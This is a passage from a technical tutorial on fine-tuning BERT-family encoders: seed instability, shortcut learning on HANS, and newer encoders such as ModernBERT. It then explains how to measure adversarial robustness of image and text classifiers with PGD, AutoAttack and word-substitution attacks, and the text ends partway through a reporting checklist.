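Freezing BERT can also work well if the classifier on top is powerful enough. On a task of finding names of people, places and organisations in news text, a fully fine-tuned BERT-base scored 96.4 F1 on validation data. A frozen BERT-base scored 96.1 when Devlin and colleagues combined its last four layers, and 94.9 with the last layer alone. They fed these features to a two-layer recurrent network, so the experiment doesn't show that linear probing would come as close. As with ResNets, pretraining details mattered more for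 the frozen version. Pretraining with only mask tokens, instead of the usual mixture, lowered the frozen score by 0.9 points and the fine-tuned score by 0.5.

### Runs that collapse

In *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned BERT-large 2,100 times on four GLUE tasks, changing only the random seeds. One seed set the initial values of the output layer, which has 2,048 of the model's 340 million weights, and another set the order of the training examples. On MRPC, RTE and CoLA, some runs did no better than always giving the most common answer. The standard deviation of accuracy was 6.9 points on RTE but only 0.3 points on SST-2, which has 67,000 training examples.

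On RTE, the standard deviation averaged 6.6 points among runs with the same initial output layer and 6.7 among runs with the same data order, so neither seed explained most of the variation. A few initialisations did well on several tasks. One was the best of 25 on both CoLA and RTE, second on MRPC and third of 15 on SST-2. If rankings on different tasks were unrelated, some initialisation would finish in the top three on all four tasks only about once in 200 experiments.

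The best of the 625 runs on RTE reached 77.3%, compared with about 70% in earlier reports for the same model. Part of this gain is probably luck, because Dodge and colleagues used the same 277 validation examples to choose the best run and to report its score. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) measured this effect by fine-tuning BERT-base and BERT-large 1,000 times each on MRPC. The BERT-base runs in the top 15% on validation data were only 0.09 points better than average on test data. The study also estimated how much accuracy would vary between runs if the supply of test examples were unlimited, and found a standard deviation of 0.21 points for BERT-base and 2.08 for BERT-large. On this task, choosing the best of many seeds is therefore nearly useless for BERT-base, but it helps to avoid bad runs of BERT-large.

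### Why runs collapse, and how to prevent it

Researchers had blamed failed fine-tuning runs on small datasets or on "catastrophic forgetting", in which learning the new task destroys what the model learned in pretraining. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow (2020) tested both explanations on BERT-large in *On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT*. They cut three training sets to 1,000 examples each and ran 25 seeds on each. When they trained for three epochs, many more runs failed than with the full training sets. When they trained for as many updates as the full sets would have given, only one run failed across all three tasks, although accuracy was lower because the model had seen less varied data. The number of updates therefore explained the failures better than the number of examples did.

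Forgetting occurred in the failed runs, but those runs had not learned the new task either. Their training loss stayed near ln 2, the value for guessing between two classes. Gradients in the lower layers had shrunk almost to zero, so most of the network had stopped learning while the top layers kept changing.

One cause was a missing correction in the optimiser, Adam, which scales each update using running averages of past gradients. These averages start at zero and are unreliable at first. Adam's standard correction changes the learning rate α at update t to

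$$\alpha_t = \alpha\,\frac{\sqrt{1-\beta_2^{\,t}}}{1-\beta_1^{\,t}}$$

With the usual values β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999, Adam's bias-correction factor is 0.32 at the first update, 0.15 at the tenth and 0.31 at the hundredth. The original BERT fine-tuning procedure omitted this correction, which made early updates roughly three to six times larger than Adam's designers intended. On RTE, the first hundred updates make up about a fifth of the run.

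The remedy that Mosbach and colleagues propose is to restore the correction, keep the learning rate at 2 × 10⁻⁵ and train for 20 epochs instead of three. These are their validation results over 25 seeds, with standard deviations in brackets:

| Task | Original procedure | Correction and 20 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| RTE | 50.9 (4.5) | 67.3 (2.7) |
| MRPC | 84.0 (3.9) | 90.3 (0.8) |
| CoLA | 45.6 (25.6) | 62.1 (1.8) |

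The original procedure's average accuracy on RTE is below the 53% that a model would get by always choosing the more common answer. Overfitting from longer training does not seem to be a problem on RTE, since validation accuracy did not fall even when the training loss was close to zero. The extra epochs are only for small datasets, where they take little time, because three epochs on a large dataset already provide thousands of updates.

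After this fix, runs with the same training loss still differed in validation accuracy. Anyone fine-tuning a large encoder on a few thousand examples should run at least several seeds, discard runs whose training loss never falls, and report the mean and spread as well as the best score. Dodge and colleagues also recommend checking validation accuracy several times per epoch, since weak runs can often be identified early and stopped to save computation.

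### Equal accuracy, different rules

BERT-base rarely collapses during fine-tuning, and MNLI is far too large to cause the problems above. But BERT-base models fine-tuned on MNLI can still reach the same accuracy in very different ways.

In most MNLI pairs where every word of the second sentence appears in the first, the first sentence implies the second. A model can therefore score well with the shortcut "same words, so implied". *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) reports 2,158 MNLI training pairs that support this shortcut and 261 that contradict it. In 133 of the 261, only the first sentence contains a negation, so a model could handle them with another shortcut, such as treating "not" as a sign of contradiction.

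They built a test set called HANS from sentence templates, in which shortcuts like this one give the right answer for half the pairs and the wrong answer for the other half. Their BERT model did well on MNLI but scored 0% on pairs that swap subject and object, like the dog and cat above. It may have had the necessary grammar, since other tests had shown that the same pretrained BERT could match verbs to their subjects. The researchers mainly blame the MNLI training data, which rarely requires a model to use that grammar. Adding HANS-like examples to the training set reduced the errors.

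One model could be a fluke, so McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT-base on MNLI 100 times. Only the output layer's initial weights and the order of the examples changed. Accuracy on MNLI's validation set stayed between 83.6% and 84.8%, and any two models gave the same label to 93.1% of its examples on average. Their accuracy on HANS pairs that break the same-words shortcut varied far more:

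| First sentence | Second sentence (not implied) | Lowest | Mean | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The doctor visited the lawyer. | The lawyer visited the doctor. | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| The tourist by the manager saw the artists. | The artists saw the manager. | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| The actors saw the author who the judge advised. | The author saw the judge. | 9% | 33% | 67% |
| The doctors saw the athlete and the judge. | The athlete saw the judge. | 12% | 45% | 72% |
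| The student was stopped by the doctor. | The student stopped the doctor. | 0% | 1% | 4% |

Guessing would score 50%, so the average model did worse than chance on every row. All 100 models failed on passive sentences, which suggests a systematic gap in what BERT learns from MNLI. On the other rows, success depended heavily on the seed. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a later finding that sorting these models by HANS score gives almost the same two groups as sorting them by whether one model's weights can change into another's without passing through a region of high loss. The models that use sentence structure and the ones that rely on shared words therefore seem to be separate solutions, and neither group has higher MNLI accuracy.

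For a new task, the practical defence is to guess which shortcuts a model could learn from the training data and write test examples where those shortcuts give the wrong answer. A complaints classifier might rely on the word "refund", so its tests should include messages from satisfied customers who mention refunds. The tests should be run on models fine-tuned with several seeds, with some examples held back for the final check. HANS uses fixed sentences, while an attacker searches for changes that fool a particular model, so a good HANS score doesn't establish adversarial robustness.

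### Further pretraining and intermediate tasks

More pretraining before fine-tuning can raise accuracy when the new task uses specialised language and unlabelled text is plentiful. The model is still trained to predict hidden words, but on text from the new field. In *Don't Stop Pretraining*, Gururangan, Marasović and colleagues (2020) tested this on eight classification tasks using biomedical and computer science papers, news and reviews. It improved accuracy whether labelled examples were scarce or plentiful. Continuing to pretrain on the task's own texts, without their labels, improved accuracy further. This second step needs much less text, so it is a sensible first experiment when there is no large collection from the field.

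The same approach can adapt a model to another language. *moBERTo* (2026) continued pretraining ModernBERT, a newer English encoder, on about 60 billion tokens of Portuguese, and the result beat earlier Portuguese encoders on most tasks. *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining* (2026) found that spending part of this extra pretraining on predicting the next word, before returning to predicting hidden words, helps.

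Intermediate-task training instead uses labelled data from a larger, related task, which the model learns before the target task. Dodge and colleagues list earlier results in which this raised BERT-large's score on RTE from 70.0% to 83.4%, higher than the best of their own 625 seeds. On MRPC and CoLA, it changed the score by 0.2 points or less. RTE is a small task of the same kind as MNLI, so training on the larger MNLI first helped it more.

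The best intermediate task is not always obviously related to the target task. *Intermediate-Task Transfer Learning with Pretrained Models for Natural Language Understanding* (2020) found that tasks requiring complex reasoning, such as choosing a plausible continuation of a story, tended to help RoBERTa most. It also found signs that some intermediate tasks hurt performance by making the model forget its pretraining. A comparison of intermediate tasks should therefore include a model fine-tuned directly on the target task, with several seeds for each model.

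### ModernBERT and its successors

Warner, Chaffin and colleagues introduced ModernBERT in *Smarter, Better, Faster, Longer* (2024). It is an encoder that uses techniques from recent text generators. They trained it on 2 trillion tokens, including computer code. It accepts inputs of up to 8,192 tokens, compared with 512 for BERT. Only every third layer lets each token draw on the whole text. The other layers use a window of 128 tokens, which saves time on long inputs.

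The table gives GLUE validation scores for the base versions of four encoders. DeBERTaV3 was pretrained to detect which tokens in a text another model had replaced, so it could learn from every token.

| Task | BERT | RoBERTa | DeBERTaV3 | ModernBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 85.4 | 87.6 | 90.0 | 89.1 |
| QQP | 91.4 | 91.9 | 92.4 | 92.1 |
| QNLI | 91.6 | 92.8 | 94.0 | 93.9 |
| SST-2 | 93.1 | 94.8 | 95.6 | 96.0 |
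| CoLA | 59.0 | 63.6 | 69.2 | 65.1 |
| STS-B | 89.4 | 91.2 | 91.6 | 91.8 |
| MRPC | 89.5 | 90.2 | 89.5 | 92.2 |
| RTE | 78.2 | 78.7 | 83.8 | 87.4 |
| Reported average | 84.7 | 86.4 | 88.1 | 88.4 |

BERT-base averages 79.6 in the first table and 84.7 here, mainly because of differences in test data, metrics and fine-tuning. Its QQP score alone rises from 71.2 to 91.4. GLUE averages from different papers are comparable only if their methods match.

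ModernBERT's small lead over DeBERTaV3 also needs careful interpretation. Warner and colleagues fine-tuned ModernBERT on MNLI before RTE, MRPC and STS-B, and took the older models' scores from other publications. On the five tasks without this intermediate step, DeBERTaV3 scores higher on four and averages a point higher. *ModernBERT or DeBERTaV3?* (2025) made a fairer comparison by training both designs on the same French text. DeBERTaV3 was more accurate overall and learned more from a given amount of data, while ModernBERT was faster. *Pretraining and Benchmarking Modern Encoders for Latvian* (2026) likewise found that a DeBERTa model beat ModernBERT-style models on nearly all the tasks tested.

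On one consumer graphics card, with short texts of varying length, ModernBERT-base processed 147,000 tokens per second, BERT-base 90,000 and DeBERTaV3-base 35,000. DeBERTaV3 is also a poor starting point for search systems that compare text vectors. It scored 20.2 on a standard set of search tasks, compared with 38.9 for BERT and 41.6 for ModernBERT. For classification, DeBERTaV3 is worth trying first if the texts are short and speed doesn't matter. Otherwise, ModernBERT is the better first choice.

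The Ettin encoders from *Seq vs Seq* follow the ModernBERT recipe with public data and come in six sizes. Their GLUE average rises from 79.2 with 17 million parameters to 87.2 with 68 million and 88.9 with 150 million, but reaches only 91.6 with a billion. Better training may therefore matter most for small models. *ModernELECTRA* (Shtopko, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026) combines DeBERTaV3's replaced-word task with a second task that makes each token's vector carry information about its neighbours. Its 31-million-parameter English model averages 86.0, above BERT-base, which is more than three times as large.

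*NeoBERT* (Le Breton, Fournier and colleagues, 2025) introduced another successor, a 250-million-parameter encoder that beat ModernBERT on a broad benchmark of text vectors after identical fine-tuning. *mmBERT* (Marone, Weller and colleagues, 2025) introduced one that covers more than 1,800 languages. ModernBERT's design has become the usual basis for single-language encoders, according to *MoganBert-TR* (2026), which describes one for Turkish.

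A new encoder needs its own search over fine-tuning settings. For ModernBERT-base, the best learning rates on GLUE were 5 × 10⁻⁵ and 8 × 10⁻⁵, at or above the top of the range recommended for BERT.

### Fine-tuned encoders and prompted language models

A large language model can classify text from written instructions, with few or no labelled examples. Whether it beats a fine-tuned encoder depends on the task. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* compared the two on film reviews (IMDB and SST-2), news topics (AG News) and encyclopedia categories (DBPedia). The fine-tuned encoders matched or outperformed GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and were much cheaper and faster.

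*State of the Art in Text Classification for South Slavic Languages* (2025) found more mixed results with prompts that contained no examples. Most language models equalled or beat an encoder fine-tuned on a large labelled dataset on sentiment, but the encoder beat most of them on topic and especially on genre. This is probably because people largely agree on what "positive" and "negative" mean, while the boundaries between genres depend on the annotators' conventions, which a fine-tuned model can learn from thousands of examples.

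Encoders can also compete with large language models in languages with little training text. Marone and colleagues report that an encoder classified text in such languages with accuracy similar to that of OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. On the Latvian tasks, large language models did not consistently beat the best encoder.

Stronger language models have come out since these comparisons, so the accuracy results may already be out of date. The encoders' advantage of being smaller should last longer. Among the matched models from *Seq vs Seq*, an encoder with 150 million parameters scored 89.2% on MNLI after fine-tuning, and a text generator with 400 million scored 88.2%. A team with a few thousand labels can compare a current language model with a fine-tuned encoder on the same held-out examples from its own task, measuring both errors and cost per thousand texts.

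## Measuring how well an adapted model resists adversarial inputs

Two people who run the same model on the same test images will get the same clean accuracy, but they may get very different robust accuracies depending on the attacks they use. Nobody can try every change within the budget, so a better attack might have fooled the model on more images. A measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper limit on the true one, and most of the work in measuring it is making sure that the attack was strong.

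### Fixing the rules for an image attack

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) advises testers to state in advance what the attacker wants, may change and knows. Testers of an adapted ResNet usually count any wrong answer as a success for the attacker, let each pixel value change by at most 4/255 or 8/255, and assume that the attacker knows all the weights. The last assumption is less pessimistic than it sounds, since the attacker may be able to download the backbone from the same public page the developer used.

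ε normally refers to pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1. But most ResNet code first normalises the image by subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation of about 0.22. If the attack adds its changes after that step, a nominal budget of 4/255 allows a real change of less than 1/255, and the model looks far more robust than it is. Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models*, avoid the problem by making normalisation part of the model, so that the attack works on the raw pixel values.

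### Projected gradient descent

The simplest common attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), takes a single step. It holds the weights fixed, computes how the loss depends on each pixel, and moves every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient each time:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\epsilon}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x^{t}), y)\big)\Big)$$

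Here xᵗ is the image after t steps, y is the correct label and α is the step size. The projection Π returns any pixel more than ε from its original value to the nearest allowed value. The attack also keeps every pixel within the valid range.

Suppose a pixel has the value 100 on the 0-to-255 scale, with ε = 4 and α = 1. The attack starts from a random point within the budget, say 102. Three upward steps take the pixel to 103, 104 and 105, and the projection returns it to 104. If the gradient then changes sign, the next step takes it to 103. Each step also updates all the other pixels.

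*Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) used fairly typical attack settings, with 20 steps of ε/4 from each of three random starting points. An image counted as robust only if the attack failed in all three runs. The 20 steps total 5ε, enough to cross the allowed range more than twice.

A tester can check that the attack has enough steps by doubling the number and seeing whether accuracy falls further. *Smooth Adversarial Training* (2020) reports this check for an adversarially trained ResNet-50, whose accuracy was 48.7% after 5 steps, 43.7% after 10, 42.7% after 50 and 42.3% after 200. Stopping at 5 steps would have overstated the model's robustness by more than six percentage points, while going from 50 to 200 made little difference.

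### AutoAttack

PGD can fail even with many steps. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, blame its fixed step size and its usual loss function, cross-entropy. The gradient of that loss is

$$\nabla_x L = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x s_y + \sum_{i \neq y} p_i\,\nabla_x s_i$$

where sᵢ is the score for class i and pᵢ is the probability that the model computes from the scores. When the model is almost certain of the correct class y, p_y is close to 1 and the other probabilities are close to 0, so the whole gradient nearly vanishes.

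For example, suppose the correct class in a two-class task scores 5 higher than the wrong class. The wrong class then has a probability of 0.7%, which leaves a small but usable gradient. Multiplying both scores by 100 changes none of the model's answers, but it widens the gap to 500 and lowers the wrong class's probability to about 10⁻²¹⁷. 32-bit arithmetic rounds this to zero, so the gradient is zero and PGD can't move from its starting point. Croce and Hein found almost exactly this problem in one published CIFAR-10 defence, and dividing its scores by a constant made PGD much more effective.

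They therefore proposed a loss that does not depend on the scale of the scores:

$$\mathrm{DLR} = -\,\frac{s_y - \max_{i \neq y} s_i}{s_{(1)} - s_{(3)}}$$

The denominator is the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. Multiplying all the scores by 100 multiplies the numerator and denominator equally, so the loss stays the same.

AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein introduced in the same paper, runs four attacks:

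- a version of PGD that maximises cross-entropy, starts with steps of 2ε and halves them when progress stalls;
- the same method with a version of the DLR loss that aims at nine wrong classes in turn;
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that alters the answer;
- Square Attack, which needs no gradients and may query the model up to 5,000 times.

An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it, so the four together can lower accuracy much more than any one alone. Suppose two attacks each fool the model on 40 of 100 images, with 25 images in common. The model classifies 60 images correctly under each attack alone, but it resists both attacks on only 45.

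Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published models. In all but two cases it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, and for 13 models it was more than 10% lower. AutoAttack remains the standard tool of RobustBench, the main public ranking of robust image models, according to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026).

Many downstream tasks have few classes, which limits the use of the DLR loss. It needs at least three classes, its targeted version needs four, and using the usual nine targets requires ten. Someone testing a two-class medical model has to change the loss and report the change. AutoAttack is also slow. Ngnawé and colleagues could test a model at budgets from 0 to 16/255 in five minutes with the step-adjusting PGD alone, but AutoAttack took between four hours and more than a day. The results were often close. For one transformer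 adapted to Aircraft, robust accuracy at 4/255 was 32.0% with the fast attack and 31.4% with AutoAttack. It makes sense to use the fast attack during development and AutoAttack for the final figure.

The software used to run an attack also affects the result. *AttackBench* (2024) compared more than 100 implementations of gradient-based attacks and found that very few outperformed the rest. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) report how close each implementation came to the best result any of them achieved. On CIFAR-10, the step-adjusting PGD scored 90.9% in one library and 26% in another. They attribute such differences to details like the loss function and the number of restarts.

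### Checks for masked gradients

A model has masked gradients when adversarial examples exist but its gradients don't lead an attack towards them. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from one machine learning conference and found that seven relied on this effect. Its attacks broke six of the seven completely and one partially.

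For example, if a program rounds pixel values before passing them to the network, a tiny change to a pixel usually has no effect on the output, so the computed gradient is zero. Athalye and colleagues get round this by running the rounding step normally but computing the gradient as if the step's output equalled its input. For defences that add random noise, they average the gradient over many random draws.

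Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer (2026), in *Evasion Attacks*, tested rounding on a small network that classifies handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. PGD at ε = 0.15 lowered its accuracy to 32.5%, and reducing the attacked images to 16 shades of grey raised it to 46.6%. PGD had produced those images without accounting for the rounding, so the gain shows how rounding performs against an attacker who doesn't know about it. Hummel and colleagues present it only as an illustration.

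Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs of masked gradients. *Improving Accuracy-robustness Trade-off via Pixel Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2024) reports results for all five on an adversarially trained model:

| What should happen | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Many steps beat one step | 43.7% with 20 steps, 76.3% with one |
| Attacking the model directly beats attacking a substitute | 43.7% directly, 59.2% with images made for another network |
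| Accuracy falls as ε grows | 43.7%, 10.7%, 0.5% and 0% at 8, 16, 32 and 64/255 |
| An unlimited budget drives accuracy to zero | 0% at 255/255 |
| Random search finds nothing that PGD missed | No errors among 100 random points around each surviving image |

Each check follows from what the attacker is allowed to do. Every change within a budget of 4/255 is also within a budget of 8/255, so the best attack at the larger budget succeeds at least as often. At 255/255 the attacker can replace the image with any other image, so no classifier can withstand the attack. The random search in the last row tries rather few points, since Athalye and colleagues suggest 100,000 or more.

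For an adapted ResNet, a good substitute model is a second copy of the same checkpoint, fine-tuned on the same data. If images made to fool the copy fool the tested model more often than images made by running PGD directly on the tested model, the PGD attack needs fixing.

These checks catch real mistakes. In the original tests of a defence called Sabre, accuracy was higher under 100-step PGD than under one-step FGSM. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) lists this among several flaws in those tests and reports that correcting one line of code broke the defence.

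Passing all five checks does not prove that a model is robust. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022) describes a defence that adds random noise inside the network. The defence shows none of the five signs, yet it fails against an attack that averages gradients over the noise. Pintor, Demetrio and Sotgiu (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, propose six automatic tests for faults in the attack's search. Durgule found that models with very different robust accuracies had similar loss curves under attack, and therefore warns against judging robustness from that search alone.

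### Expected robustness

Robust accuracy at one budget says nothing about smaller changes. Ngnawé and colleagues propose a second figure, expected robustness, which is the average accuracy over all budgets from zero to the target:

$$\mathrm{Acc}_{[0,\epsilon]} = \frac{1}{\epsilon}\int_0^{\epsilon} \mathrm{Acc}_{e}\; de$$

In practice, the tester measures accuracy at steps of 1/255 and joins the points with straight lines. For a target of 4/255, with A₀ as clean accuracy and A₄ as robust accuracy at 4/255, this gives

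$$\mathrm{Acc}_{[0,\,4/255]} \approx \frac{1}{4}\left(\frac{A_0}{2} + A_1 + A_2 + A_3 + \frac{A_4}{2}\right)$$

Here are two invented models, with accuracies in per cent:

| Model | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 3/255 | 4/255 | Expected robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 80 | 62 | 42 | 25 | 60.4 |
| B | 70 | 63 | 56 | 48 | 40 | 55.5 |

For model A, the sum is 45 + 80 + 62 + 42 + 12.5 = 241.5, and a quarter of that is 60.4.

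Model A has the higher expected robustness because it is much more accurate on images with little or no alteration, but model B is clearly better against an attacker who always uses the full budget. The average suits settings where some inputs are unaltered and others are changed by varying amounts. A tester who expects mostly large changes can give them more weight. Ngnawé and colleagues use expected robustness to compare ways of increasing ε during adversarial training. It usefully supplements clean and robust accuracy but can't replace them, since a high value may mostly reflect good clean accuracy.

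### A robustness table that fails the checks

John and Behmanush (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Robustness in Fine-tuned Models*, set out to help researchers choose a pretrained model that will resist attack. They fine-tuned ImageNet versions of ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and MobileNet-V2 on four image datasets. They then applied random noise, FGSM and PGD with budgets from 0.001 to 0.5, and reported the lowest and highest accuracy under each attack. These are some of the lowest figures, in per cent:

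| Model and dataset | Clean | Random noise | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 92.4 | 40.3 | 23.0 | 23.2 |
| ResNet-50, MNIST | 99.5 | 7.3 | 36.9 | 31.9 |
| DenseNet-121, MNIST | 99.7 | 24.7 | 33.2 | 21.2 |
| MobileNet-V2, MNIST | 99.5 | 90.1 | 10.2 | 69.6 |

If the budgets really reached 0.5, a working attack could not have produced the first row. Carlini and colleagues point out that a budget of 0.5 lets the attacker turn every image into the same grey square. The model must give all these squares the same label, which is right for only 10% of the CIFAR-10 test images. A working attack would therefore leave at most 10% accuracy, but John and Behmanush report at least 23.2% under PGD. PGD also does no better than FGSM, although it takes many steps.

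The results at the other end of the range also look wrong. A change of 0.001 is about a quarter of one step on the 0-to-255 scale, so it should have almost no effect. Yet ResNet-50's highest accuracy on CIFAR-10 under random noise is 51.2%, 41 points below its clean accuracy. The code may have prepared the attacked images differently from the clean ones, but it is hard to tell because the paper doesn't give the number of PGD steps or the step size. For DenseNet-121, the reported results for random noise and FGSM are identical to two decimal places on both CIFAR-100 and SVHN, a dataset of house-number images, which suggests a copying error or a repeated run.

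The MNIST rows show why such a table shouldn't be used to rank models. MobileNet-V2 has the highest accuracy of the three models under PGD (69.6%) and the lowest under FGSM (10.2%). John and Behmanush conclude that it defends well on MNIST, but FGSM fooled it on about 90% of the images at some budget in the same range, so the 69.6% mainly shows that PGD was not working. Ranking the models by the lowest figure in each row wouldn't work either, because each figure is only an upper limit on accuracy under attack. With working attacks at a budget of 0.5, all three models would probably score close to zero.

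The results from Hummel and colleagues on MNIST look as they should:

| ε | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.6% | 98.6% |
| 0.05 | 95.0% | 93.9% |
| 0.10 | 84.6% | 75.1% |
| 0.15 | 60.2% | 32.5% |
| 0.20 | 27.9% | 6.0% |
| 0.30 | 1.7% | 0.4% |

Accuracy falls with every increase in ε, PGD beats FGSM at every budget above zero, and both come close to zero at the end.

### How attacks on text choose their words

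Most attacks on text work by trial and error. A typical word-substitution attack first estimates which words matter most, for instance by deleting each one and measuring how far the score for the correct class falls. It then lists substitutes for the most important word, discards those that break its constraints and keeps the one that lowers the score most. It repeats this with the next word until the model's answer changes or no options remain. Other attacks misspell words, rephrase whole sentences or add distracting text.

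A test of adversarial robustness has to search for changes to the input that make the model fail. Hummel and colleagues instead applied a fixed series of edits, such as replacing letters with digits, to spam messages and found that a fine-tuned DistilBERT still recognised them as spam. They describe this as a controlled test of small changes and make no claim about an attacker who searches for edits that fool the model.

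*BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (Hauser, Meng and colleagues, 2021) studied four well-known word-substitution attacks. The last column gives the share of single substitutions that human raters, shown the surrounding words, thought kept the meaning.

| Attack | Source of substitutes | Constraints | Meaning kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 50 nearest words in a space where synonyms lie close together | Word similarity at least 0.5, sentence similarity at least 0.878 | 24% |
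| PWWS | Synonyms from the WordNet dictionary | None | 13% |
| BERT-Attack | 48 suggestions from BERT's masked-word predictor | Sentence similarity at least 0.2, at most 40% of words changed | 7% |
| BAE | 50 suggestions from a masked-word predictor | Sentence similarity at least 0.936 | 3% |

BAE has the strictest sentence threshold and the worst ratings, so an attack needs a separate check on each word as well.

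An attack's success rate also depends on how the program applies its similarity threshold. The original TextFooler compares each new version of a text with the previous version, so a series of small changes can add up to a large one. When Hauser and colleagues made it compare every version with the original text, its success rate on AG News fell from 85% to 25% at the same nominal threshold.

The tester can run a grammar checker on the text before and after the attack and reject any edit that adds errors. The tester also needs to limit how many times the attack queries the model. Ranking the words of a 200-word review takes about 200 queries, and trying 50 substitutes for each of ten words takes another 500. An attacker with a copy of the model can easily make this many queries, but a website might block someone who submits 700 versions of one review. Results from attacks with different query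 limits are not comparable, even on the same model.

### Attack success rate

Text studies often report the attack success rate, which follows from the two accuracies:

$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{\text{clean accuracy} - \text{accuracy under attack}}{\text{clean accuracy}}$$

Comparing models by attack success rate alone can be misleading. Suppose one model has 95% clean accuracy and 38% accuracy under attack. The attack success rate is (95 − 38) / 95 = 60%. A second model has 60% clean accuracy and 30% under attack, so the attack success rate is 50%. The attack succeeds less often against the second model, but the first gives more correct answers both with and without an attack.

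The denominator also varies between papers. Cinà and colleagues divide by all inputs, including those the model already got wrong. By that definition, the second model's rate would be 70%.

Sampling error also matters, since slow attacks often limit tests to about 1,000 texts. If accuracy under attack is 30% on a random sample of that size, the 95% margin of error is nearly three percentage points. A two-point difference between models tested on separate samples could easily be due to chance.

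### Do successful attacks keep the meaning?

Hauser and colleagues estimate that between 96% and 99% of successful attacks on BERT do not preserve meaning. They calculated this from ratings of single substitutions, because the raters did not judge complete attacked texts. If each substitution independently keeps the meaning with probability q, a text with i substitutions keeps its meaning with probability qⁱ. TextFooler's q is 0.24, so this probability is 24% for one substitution, 6% for two and 1% for three. Averaging over the number of substitutions in real attacks gives a probability of about 4% for TextFooler and 1% for BAE.

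The substitutions in a text are not really independent. Hauser and colleagues argue that their estimate therefore overstates how many attacks preserve meaning, because readers are less likely to accept a sentence with several odd words than one with a single odd word. That seems reasonable, but a change in meaning does not always change the correct label. If an attack turns "pizza" into "pasta" in a glowing restaurant review, the review is still positive, and a model that now calls it negative has made a real mistake. The estimate is strong evidence that these attacks violate their own requirement to preserve meaning, but it doesn't show that 96% to 99% of the model's errors were excusable. Raters would have to label the complete texts to determine how many were.

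As Morris and colleagues also found, stricter similarity thresholds make attacks much less successful. With a minimum word similarity of 0.8 and a minimum sentence similarity of 0.9, TextFooler's success rate fell to 7.5% on AG News and 11.1% on Yelp reviews. Stricter thresholds also exclude some valid edits, so these figures may understate BERT's weakness.

### Easy to find, rare at random

In *Quantifying Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2022) measured both how often an attack succeeds and how common adversarial substitutions are. Their attack fooled BERT on 89.9% of 1,000 film reviews that it had classified correctly, by changing about 4.5 words in reviews that averaged 215 words. They then drew 5,000 random combinations of substitutes for each review, changing up to a quarter of its words. For 90.66% of the reviews, BERT stayed correct on more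 than 90% of the combinations.

Both results can be true because a text allows so many combinations of word substitutions. Suppose ten words in a text each have five possible substitutes. Including the original words, there are 6¹⁰ combinations, or about 60 million. If one in a million fools the model, there are about 60 adversarial texts for an attack to find, but a random sample of 5,000 has only about a 0.5% chance of including one. This helps explain how BERT can work well on ordinary text and still fail against an attacker, and it means that random synonym replacement is a poor test of robustness to attack.

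When only a few words may change, a tester can check every combination of substitutes and guarantee that none changes the model's prediction. Yang and colleagues did this for 200 texts per task. On the film reviews, BERT withstood every single-word substitution in 87% of the texts and every combination of up to three in 62%. The three-word check took nearly two hours for each text that passed, so it is practical only for short texts or small samples. The guarantee covers only the substitutes on the tester's list.

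### Test sets that people have checked

Another approach is to test the model on a fixed set of adversarial texts whose labels people have confirmed. For AdvGLUE, released in 2021, the developers altered examples from five GLUE tasks using 14 attack methods and had people check the results. Around 90% of the automatically generated examples had changed meaning or misled the annotators, which is consistent with Hauser and colleagues' findings.

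Adversarial NLI, from 2019, uses human writers instead of an attack program. Each writer read a passage and tried to write a second sentence that would make a model misjudge how the two were related. Other people verified the successful attempts. The writers worked against BERT-large in the first round and stronger RoBERTa models in the next two. Because they wrote new sentences instead of making small edits to existing ones, a low score reveals weaknesses in language understanding but does not measure robustness to changes of a limited size.

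AdvGLUE and Adversarial NLI test every model on the same questions, which makes comparison easier. But their examples target other models and, like HANS, cannot replace a search for inputs that fool the adapted model. A high AdvGLUE score should therefore be reported with the results of an attack on the model itself. The first round of Adversarial NLI is also biased against a particular BERT-large model, because its test examples were chosen for fooling that model. That model's low score is therefore of little use for comparing it with others.

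### What a robustness report must state

For any model:

- the pretrained checkpoint, the method of adaptation and any processing of inputs before they reach the model;
- the number of test inputs, how the tester chose them, and clean accuracy on those same inputs;
- what the attacker knows and which wrong answers count as success;
- the attack's name, software version, settings and random seeds.

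For images:

- the norm, ε and the pixel scale to which ε refers;
- the loss, step size, number of steps and number of restarts;
- robust accuracy at several budgets, counting an image as robust only if it survives every attack;
- the results of the checks for masked gradients, including any that failed.

For text:

- the source of substitutes, every similarity threshold, and whether the program compares each edit with the original text;
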